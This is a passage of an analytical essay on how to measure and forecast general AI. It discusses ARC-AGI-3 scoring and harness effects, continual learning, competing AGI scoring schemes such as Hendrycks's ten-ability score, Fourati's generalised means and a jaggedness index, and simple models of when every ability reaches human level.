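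It's less clear that these models need as few examples as people do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how a developer could get around the test by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles would be very different from those it had practised. The foundation believes this happened with both tests, whether or not anybody intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by ARC's numbering, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although nobody had told the model the numbering.

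A model like this sees only three examples of a particular rule, but it may have already seen a vast number of puzzles of the same type. So its score is good evidence of high final skill, but not of how few examples it needs to learn something unfamiliar.

Human reasoning depends partly on knowledge of the subject, although the foundation argues that only AI reasoning does. In a 1982 experiment, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people which cards they would turn over to check whether a rule had been broken. About three-quarters chose correctly when the rule was about the legal drinking age, but almost nobody did when a rule with the same logic was about letters and numbers.

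### Exploring an unfamiliar environment

ARC-AGI-3 removes the examples. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, such as direction keys and a click. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things, and then use what it has learned on a series of harder levels.

The test compares how many actions machines and people need:

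1. The scorer counts the actions the player took to finish a level.
2. It divides the human baseline by this number and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one who takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline can earn up to 115%.
3. It gives later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, and unfinished levels count as zero. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.
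4. It averages the scores across all the games.

Ten ordinary people played each game for the first time, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so 100% represents a typical successful player, and most people would score lower. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low figure, but an average well below 100% isn't surprising.

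Machines went from almost total failure to human level in about six months:

| Model | When tested (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes each picture of the game to the model, passes the model's action back and decides what the model sees from earlier turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness of July discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record grew too long, the harness also cut off the oldest moves.

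OpenAI changed both settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from one action to the next and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison on a set of games that outsiders can't see. The standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with extended reasoning turned off, 34 points higher than its best score on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses.

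Neither harness changes Astra's parameters, so the 37-point gap between its best scores comes from how much it can remember while playing. The adapter is arguably closer to how a person plays, since people remember their plan from one move to the next. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with notes alone. The adapter score is better for judging whether a machine can learn a new game at all, while the standard score is more useful for measuring how well a model decides what to write down.

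With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

This lead applies only to actions. The scoring rules don't penalize thinking, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, so a model can consider a move for as long as its developer is willing to pay. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

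Researchers also disagree about why the early scores were low. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that models struggled more with perception than with planning, because they received the picture as a grid of numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a harness designed for similar games, so it could evidently read the grid. But it stayed at 0% on another game with the same harness, and perception might still have been the obstacle there.

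Another worry is that developers trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team instead credits Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. The team also deliberately made its hidden games unlike the public ones, so practice on the public set alone shouldn't be enough to do well on them. But developers could still have trained their models on a much wider collection of games.

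By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Its table omits the harness they used, but the scores are probably comparable with Astra's 99.9%, since the table lists Astra at 99.95%. Other models in the table had much less even results. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. It is better than most people at working out a rule from examples, but very poor at finding the examples for itself. This is some of the best evidence that a machine can be good at one way of learning and bad at another, though a different harness might narrow the gap.

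### Continual learning

Playing one game doesn't make Astra better at the next, because nothing it learns changes its parameters. Companies typically train a model, fix its parameters and serve the same copy to everyone. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 0% for storing long-term memories.

Further training can teach a model new things, but it tends to damage old skills. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. The same connections stored both sets of sums, and the new training adjusted them only to reduce errors on the new set. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Margondai and colleagues report that it still affects large language models when developers train them on one thing after another.

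Mixing old examples into the new training helps. But the more a model has learned, the more old material there is to go over, and few companies would want to do this after every conversation. Companies that test a model for safety before release also have a reason not to change its parameters afterwards.

Developers mostly get around the problem by storing text outside the model. A memory tool saves notes during one conversation and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in a later one. The jump from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 gives some idea of how much a model gains from keeping its earlier thinking within a single game. It is weaker evidence about months of work, where the notes might run to thousands of pages and the model has to find the relevant note when it needs it.

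More storage doesn't always help. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a small vending-machine business over a long period, every model tested got stuck in loops in some runs. These failures were not clearly related to how much text the model could hold. The experiment is from 2025, and newer models may be steadier.

Having notes on a skill is also different from having the skill. The amnesic patient H.M. got better at mirror drawing without remembering that he had ever practised. A model with a memory tool is in nearly the opposite position, because it can read a full account of yesterday's practice but starts today with the same abilities it had before that practice. Notes can be enough when a skill consists of facts and rules, such as formatting a company's invoices. They are probably less useful for skills that people struggle to put into words.

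Other methods do change the parameters. Test-time training briefly trains a model on a puzzle's examples before it attempts the answer. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this method helped raise the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024, and helped a small model win the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Forgetting matters little here because the model only needs to learn enough to solve the current puzzle.

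A model can learn new material by training on it, but retaining that material through later training is harder. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT built SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage, writes its own study notes, trains on them, and then answers questions without the passage. The model answered 47.0% of questions correctly after training on its own notes, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

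People clearly lead on retention. None of these results so far involves a model that accumulates skills for months, as an apprentice does. Mineault and colleagues place lifelong learning among the abilities that AI researchers have rarely explored, so the results may improve quickly once more people work on it.

### Physical skills in robots

The newest robots use general-purpose models too. Developers take a model that already handles images and text and train it on recordings of people operating robot arms, so it can turn a camera picture and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into movements. In 2025 Google DeepMind said one of its Gemini Robotics models could adapt to a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. An adult could usually learn to put a new kind of lid on a lunchbox after watching once.

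Robots can also practise in simulation, which costs less than using real machines. In 2019 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The hand still completed only 20% of the hardest scrambles. Its software was a narrow system, and later methods need less practice, but the example illustrates how much experience physical skill has required.

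Robots' recent success rates vary widely with the setting. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford HAI's finding that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, though it doesn't say who measured this. A robot in a factory can be given the same few parts in the same place all day, but kitchens vary. So a robot may be highly skilled at one job and still have a narrow range. The article also gives no human success rate for comparison, and a worker who got one part in 25 wrong might not be considered good at the job.

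### Does slow learning rule out general intelligence?

Chollet's definition can be used to argue that current AI is nowhere near general intelligence. Circumstances change, so a generally intelligent system must keep learning new skills. For many of those skills there is little data, such as running a machine that exists in only one factory. Current AI needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing, so it will never have enough to learn these skills. On this view, a model with a huge number of skills still lacks general intelligence if it learned them all slowly and can't readily learn more.

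The argument's weak point is its claim about how much data AI needs. Training a model takes a vast amount of data, but a trained model can learn some new things from very little. Astra, for example, learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people did. Even a narrow system, EfficientZero, had matched people on many Atari games after the same two hours of practice. So the claim is right about how models learn language and most physical skills, but wrong about how the best ones learn small games with fixed rules. Those games are much simpler than a factory or an office, as ARC Prize itself points out when it declines to call Astra an AGI.

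Even where AI needs more data than people do, the comparison may be unfair. An adult who picks up a new game in five minutes draws on hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a couple of decades of seeing, touching and moving things, while a neural network begins its training with almost none of that.

In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people learn a new video game. They built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and fetches a key to reach a princess. People who had never seen it usually finished in about two minutes. They then made versions with the same layout and rules but different pictures. In one, plain coloured blocks replaced the key, the spikes and the monsters, so players couldn't guess what was dangerous. In others, objects blended into the background, or objects with the same function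 no longer looked alike.

Players got slower as familiar cues disappeared, and took over 20 minutes when nearly all of them were gone. The most important cues were very general. Objects standing out as objects, and similar things looking similar, mattered more than a key looking like a key. Hiding the meaning of the objects hardly affected a reinforcement learning program, which had no prior knowledge of facts such as spikes being sharp.

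ARC-AGI-3 removes some of these advantages by leaving out keys, letters and other cultural symbols. But its games still rely on objects that hold together, basic geometry, simple physics and characters that seem to pursue goals. Chollet considers these part of the basic knowledge that all people share, so the test still suits human players fairly well. Judging by Dubey's results, people would probably do much worse without these features.

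The size of the head start is hard to estimate. Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around two million bytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. On this estimate, children learn from a lot of data. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason.

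Evolution can't have supplied much detailed knowledge either. The human genome has about 3 billion letters with four possibilities each, so it holds less than 800 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes. Whatever people inherit must therefore be compact, such as a tendency to notice objects or a good method of learning. This somewhat weakens the excuse that AI needs more data because evolution already gave people a large supply, since it suggests that people also inherit an efficient way to learn.

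Whether these advantages should count depends on the question. Chollet's definition adjusts for prior knowledge, so someone using it to judge which system is more intelligent should discount part of the human lead. A forecaster predicting whether a machine could take over a job next year shouldn't discount any of it, because employers don't care whether a new worker learns the job quickly thanks to evolution, childhood or talent. For the same reason, the forecaster shouldn't count a model's years' worth of training on text against it if it can then learn the job from a short manual.

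For each way of learning, this table shows whether general-purpose models or people lead on the measure that the evidence best supports. The dates are those of the evidence.

| Way of learning | Yardstick | Who leads | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absorbing facts from text | Wider range | Models | 2024 |
| Absorbing facts from text | Fewer examples | People | 2023 |
| Translating into Kalamang from a grammar book | Higher final skill | Roughly level, against one person | 2024 |
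| Learning language from up to 100 million words | Fewer examples | People | 2025 |
| Inferring a rule from examples (ARC-AGI-2) | Higher final skill | Models | November 2026 |
| Exploring a new game (ARC-AGI-3), with notes only | Fewer examples, counted as actions | People at the human baseline | September 2026 |
| Exploring a new game (ARC-AGI-3), with reasoning kept | Fewer examples, counted as actions | Models | September 2026 |
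| Continual learning | Longer retention | People | 2026 |
| Physical skills | Wider range | People | 2026 |

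## What "general" and "human level" mean for an uneven system

Two forecasters could agree on every row of that table and still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, because they might disagree about which rows a machine has to win. A forecaster therefore has to list the abilities that count, choose the people to compare the machine with, and decide whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

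### A score built from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) sets the bar for AGI at a well-educated adult, whom an AI must equal or surpass in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. It assigns ten points to each of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, and a system that earned all 100 would be an AGI. Each ability's points are divided among smaller tests. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation, which means discovering a hidden rule for sorting cards from simple feedback on each attempt.

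| Ability (share of full marks) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

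GPT-5's total score is more than twice GPT-4's, but both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. The tests for this include repeating a grocery list from an earlier conversation and formatting a balance sheet the way the user explained earlier in the week.

There don't seem to be any published scores for newer models. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still used the 2025 table. Models from 2026 would probably score higher on reasoning, since that part of the test covers abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has based a forecast of AGI on the score.

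The score measures only how far a system falls short of people. GPT-5 can't earn more than ten points for mathematics however good it gets, so the total works like the invented system's capped average, which was 64 when its ordinary average was 112. This makes the score useful to a forecaster who wants to know what is still missing, but less useful for finding what a system can already do better than anyone.

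Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave out the physical skills in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, such as touch, smell and bodily movement, and test only the mind, so a system that scores 100% might be unable to fold a shirt. They warn that the score doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as judging music, and GPT-5 earned that point. Anyone forecasting when AI could run an office would presumably want planning to count for more.

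*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, notes that taking the ten abilities from psychology fixes them in advance, so a company can't see which tests its model passes and then declare that only those matter. But the definition doesn't require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions, and it doesn't make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

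Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting abilities equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that stores nothing can't build on its experience, so the two failures shouldn't count equally. He proposes weighting each ability partly by how strongly it correlates with the general factor in people, and partly by how much other abilities depend on it. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 7% for storage and 6% for speed.

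These weights would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 64%. Reynolds wanted to stop systems with poor memory from looking general, but his weights make storage count for less than before. This happens because the weights come from correlations among people. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so differences between their scores can't be used to judge how badly a mind would work if it formed none.

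His other objection is that Hendrycks and colleagues test each system only once, so they would miss it if a model scored 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow. Reynolds would retest systems after delays and without outside aids, and check whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same. He measures this by correlating the two sets of scores, but a system whose scores all fell by half would still appear perfectly stable. He also proposes separate measures of whether a system keeps what it has learned and whether it corrects its mistakes.

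### How far strengths can make up for weaknesses

A system with nine perfect scores and a zero for storage would get 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would be seriously impaired by amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Fares Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes how the scores are combined. He uses the generalised mean:

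AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on *n* abilities. The formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and then reverses the first step by raising the average to the power 1/*p*. The value of *p* controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. Take a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another:

- When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean, 50.
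- As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the square root of 90 × 10, or 30. With ten scores, it's the tenth root of their product.
- When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, 18.
- As *p* becomes more and more negative, it approaches the lowest score, 10.

Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results to get an integrated measure. GPT-5 scores 58% by the arithmetic mean (a point above the total in the table), 16% by the geometric mean and 24% on the integrated measure. GPT-4 scores 27%, 0% and 7% on the same measures.

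Multiplying by zero gives zero, so GPT-5's score for storage should reduce its geometric mean to nothing. To prevent this, Fourati replaces every zero with a small floor of 10⁻⁶. His 16% fits a floor of one millionth of full marks. He defines the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, however, and a floor of 10⁻⁶ on that scale would give about 10%. Nobody measured the floor, and a test with a few dozen questions couldn't tell a millionth from a hundredth. If we set it at 1% and leave everything else alone, the results look quite different:

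| How the scores are combined | Floor of 0.0001% | Floor of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 39% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% |
| Integrated measure | 24% | 36% |

Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30% for storage but otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, at 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. More than half of that rise comes from the first percentage point of storage. A forecaster who tracked the geometric mean might therefore mistake a small gain in memory for a sudden breakthrough.

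The results also depend on how finely the list divides abilities. Reynolds notes that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. If we combine GPT-5's 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval into a single 20% for long-term memory, its arithmetic mean rises slightly, to 61%. Its geometric mean becomes about 54%, and we no longer need a floor because none of the scores is zero.

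Dividing abilities further has the opposite effect. Fourati calculated the geometric mean of the scores on the smaller tests within each ability, and GPT-5's score for hearing fell from 60% to almost nothing, because it scored perfectly on recognising speech but zero on rhythm. To use a strict rule for combining scores, we therefore need to know how many separate abilities there are, and the psychological evidence doesn't settle that.

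There is still good reason to want a strict rule, since one bad weakness can limit everything else. Reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on keeping what one has learned. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. That match was probably a coincidence, because the best models now score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2, while a model with nine perfect scores and a zero for storage would still have a geometric mean of only 25% with his floor.

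### Measuring unevenness itself

A low score on Fourati's measure could mean that a system is uneven or that it's weak at everything. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of unevenness alone:

1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. The result, called a z-score, is 0 for a model at the human average and 1 for a model one standard deviation above it.
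2. Cap the z-scores, for example at 3 and −3, so that one enormous superhuman score doesn't swamp the rest.
3. Take the standard deviation of the capped z-scores:

J = √(((z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (zₙ − m)²) / n)

In this formula, *m* is the model's average z-score. The index is 0 when the model has the same z-score on every task, whether that score is above or below people's average. If z-scores are capped at ±3, the index reaches its maximum of 3 when half of them are 3 and half are −3.

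Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the index with two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME (a 15-question American mathematics competition) and ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | AIME 2025 (people average 6.24) | ARC-AGI-1 (people average 64.2%) | Jaggedness index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, or z = 1.99 | 41%, or z = −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, or z = 2.29 | 75%, or z = 0.47 | 0.91 |

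The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is weak evidence that Google's models are becoming less uneven, because the example is only meant to explain the method and the result depends on which tasks we test. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z-scores. If we add a third task that tests memory, such as using a skill learned last week, and both models get the lowest possible z-score, −3, the index instead rises from about 2.05 for the older model to 2.19 for the newer one.

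The two tests also have different human baselines. The people who take the AIME have already done well in an earlier competition, while the ARC-AGI-1 baseline comes from online volunteers. A model could be worse at math than the average AIME contestant and still be far better than the average adult.

The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score gives a z-score of about 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so any model that answers everything correctly will have an index of about 0.47. As models approach perfect scores, the index will move towards 0.47 even if the abilities the two tests measure are growing further apart. To measure a real trend, researchers would need many tasks, chosen in advance and hard enough to leave room for improvement, and would need to give all of them to similar groups of people.

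Because the index is unrelated to how capable a system is, Morris and colleagues would use it alongside a second measure, the general level a system reaches across all its abilities. They call this level the floor and use it to measure progress towards AGI. They argue that a system with a modest floor could cause major changes in society if it were extremely good at the right few things.

### Who counts as human level

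Google DeepMind has also produced a list of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

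DeepMind's list differs from Hendrycks's in ways that could change a forecast. It includes learning as a separate faculty, but not mathematics or reading. It also leaves speed for a separate measurement, partly because speed depends on hardware. A model that got faster and better at mathematics would directly raise its score on Hendrycks's measure but might make little progress on DeepMind's list.

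Burnell and colleagues would give a system private tests of every faculty and give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperformed. They describe three profiles a system might have:

- It is below the median person in at least one faculty, which they call a sign of significant weaknesses.
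- It is above the median person in all ten.
- It reaches the 99th percentile in all ten.

Very few average people would have the second profile, even though it sounds like the level of an average person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People's abilities are correlated, which makes such adults more common. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, close to the usual figure for mental tests, and scores followed bell curves, about one adult in 11 would be above the median in all ten. The other ten would have the first profile, which today's AI also has.

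"Human level" can therefore mean matching a typical person, who is below average at several things, or being at least average at every ability, which most people are not. Hendrycks's standard is higher still, since he describes a score of 100% as mastery of everything on the list. A forecaster who adopts either published standard should expect machines to take over some people's work before the machines meet it.

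The three profiles are hypothetical, because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In a blog post that shares their paper's title, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to create new tests.

DeepMind and Hendrycks also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, and care about what a system can do, not how. They admit this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are much more suspicious of workarounds. They call using very long inputs in place of long-term memory a "contortion" that makes AI look more general than it is.

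For example, a model with a memory tool could look up last week's grocery list in its notes. DeepMind's approach counts this as remembering the list, but under Hendrycks's, the notes may hide the model's inability to store memories at all. DeepMind's approach is more useful for forecasting whether a system can do tasks like this one, and Hendrycks's for forecasting whether it could learn a trade over several months, for which notes may not be enough.

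### Are people general?

Some researchers think general intelligence can't be defined by comparing machines with people, because people aren't generally intelligent themselves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that "human-level AI" and "AGI" can't mean the same thing, since a truly general system could do things that no person can.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar case using chess. Ordinary software easily beats Magnus Carlsen, so they conclude that he is good only by the standards of a species that is bad at chess. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they judge generality by the tasks evolution prepared them for.

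In their December 2025 dispute, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. He called brains "extremely general" but not universal, and thought the chess example was evidence of that generality. Carlsen may not play perfectly, but Hassabis found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and play it so well.

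LeCun and his co-authors answer that real brains lack the time and memory to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. A panel of 60 switches, for example, has about 10¹⁸ possible settings, so a rule that assigns yes or no to each setting amounts to a list of 10¹⁸ answers. A brain that could store 10¹⁵ bits, a generous estimate, would have room for only a thousandth of a typical list.

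The calculation is sound, but it applies to any machine with the same amount of memory. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. The rules people care about, such as "yes if more than half the switches are on", are short enough to remember. So the argument shows that nothing finite is universal, which Hassabis had already accepted, but not that people are narrow compared with the AI that anyone hopes to build.

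Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. They infer that specialised systems will tend to win, and that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and fold laundry. But real problems share a lot of structure that most possible problems lack, which is how a single algorithm, MuZero, could learn chess, Go and dozens of Atari games. The case for specialists is stronger when a developer has a fixed budget and cares mostly about one task.

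They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would reach it by being able to learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, which avoids having to test an endless list of them.

Judging a system by how quickly it learns useful new skills avoids penalising it for skills it hasn't practised, but unevenness is still a problem. Someone has to choose which new skills to test, and a system might learn games in minutes but physical work only after thousands of attempts. "Quickly" could mean from few examples or in little time, and the proposal doesn't define what makes a task useful.

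Most forecasts don't depend much on whether people deserve to be called general. The question of when AI will match people at every mental ability is clear enough either way. The dispute matters more when it changes what a machine has to do to qualify. A machine might learn new tasks as efficiently as a person long before or long after it masters everything people already know.

### Whether minds can be ranked at all

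Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, went further in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly compared the idea of a single scale of intelligence to the old mistake of arranging animals on a ladder with people at the top.

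Intelligence has no single scale, but some comparisons are still clear. Strength has many parts too, and Mike Tyson is still stronger than Scott Alexander's grandmother. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities in Hendrycks's table and the same on the other three, so no weighting of the abilities could put GPT-4 ahead.

How often one person is better than another at every ability depends on how closely the abilities are related. If people differed at random on ten unrelated abilities, one person would be better at all ten in only one pair out of 512. If any two abilities correlated at 0.5, this would happen in about one pair in five or six. Someone who is better at eight or nine of the ten will still come out ahead under most sensible weightings. A rough ordering is therefore possible even across many abilities, and the positive correlations between AI models' benchmark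 scores suggest that one often exists among models.

Comparing models with people is harder, because each is far ahead of the other at something. The median adult can learn a skill and keep it, while GPT-5 knows more facts, so which one is ahead overall depends on how much weight each ability gets. Kelly has a point about this comparison, at least for now.

He also argued that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. That may be true of systems built at the same time with the same resources. But a modern phone takes better pictures than most digital cameras from 2000, even though it takes worse ones than the best camera of its year. To surpass people at everything, a machine has to be better than a person at each ability, but it doesn't have to match the best possible specialist. Human brains involve trade-offs too,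 because they have to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts.

If a system ever has the second of DeepMind's three profiles, it will score at least as high as the median adult however the ten faculties are weighted. Until then, anyone who gives a date for human-level AI also has to say which weaknesses the system may still have.

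## Timing when every ability is needed

Under the strictest standard, an AI is general only if it reaches human level in every ability on the list. General AI therefore arrives when the last of those abilities does, however early the others came.

### Waiting for the last of ten

If machines still lack ten abilities, and each has about an 18% chance of arriving in any given year however long researchers have already waited, then the wait for each one follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 years. The chance that a particular ability has arrived after *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/5), which reaches 50% at about 3.5 years.

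If the ten arrive independently, the chance that all of them have arrived is that figure raised to the tenth power:

P(all ten) = (1 − e^(−t/5))¹⁰

The chance that every ability has arrived is 1 in 1,024 at 3.5 years. It reaches 50% at about 13.5 years, when each ability has a 93.3% chance of having arrived.

The mean is the sum of the separate waits. The first of the ten abilities arrives after 5/10 of a year on average, the next after another 5/9, and so on until the last, which takes another 5 years. The total is 5 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1), or about 14.6 years.

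| What the system needs | Median wait (years) | Mean wait (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular ability | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Any eight of the ten | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Any nine of the ten | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| All ten | 13.5 | 14.6 |
| All of a list of 20 | 16.9 | 18.0 |

A forecaster who thinks each ability will probably arrive within four years should therefore expect to wait more than a decade for all ten abilities. Doubling the length of the list adds only about three years to the wait, but allowing the system to lack one ability shortens it by five. So the wait depends more on whether the system may lack an ability than on how finely the list divides abilities.

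All this assumes the arrivals are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, all ten abilities would arrive on the same day, and the median wait for the whole list would be 3.5 years again. The truth is presumably in between, since faster chips and better training methods help with many abilities at once.

Even a very strong correlation between the dates when abilities arrive leaves a good part of the delay. Suppose each ability's date follows a bell curve centred on 2032, with a standard deviation of four years. If the dates are independent, the last ability arrives about 6.2 years after 2032 on average. If every pair of dates correlates at 0.5, the delay is 4.4 years, and at 0.9 it is still 1.9 years, because the delay is proportional to the square root of one minus the correlation.

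We can't use benchmark correlations to choose between these figures, because they contain no information about when each ability reaches human level. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 tasks from American jobs, and finds that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks rather than abruptly at a few at a time. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

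This supports correlated arrival, but only for text-based work that a language model could plausibly do. Mertens and colleagues left out tasks like lifting patients and fixing pipes, so their study doesn't measure how far behind those tasks are. The projected success rates also fall short of "every task". If someone's week consists of ten such tasks and failures are independent, a model with an 88% success rate on each will complete all ten in 28% of weeks, and a model with a 97% success rate will do so in 74%.

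Correlation also matters much less if one ability is far harder than the rest. Suppose nine abilities have a mean wait of 5 years and the tenth has a mean of 20. With independent arrivals, the mean wait for all ten is about 24.4 years. If the waits are perfectly correlated, so that good luck shortens every wait in the same proportion, the mean is 20 years. When one ability is this much harder, a forecaster should spend most of her effort on it.

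### Why the first human-level system would be superhuman

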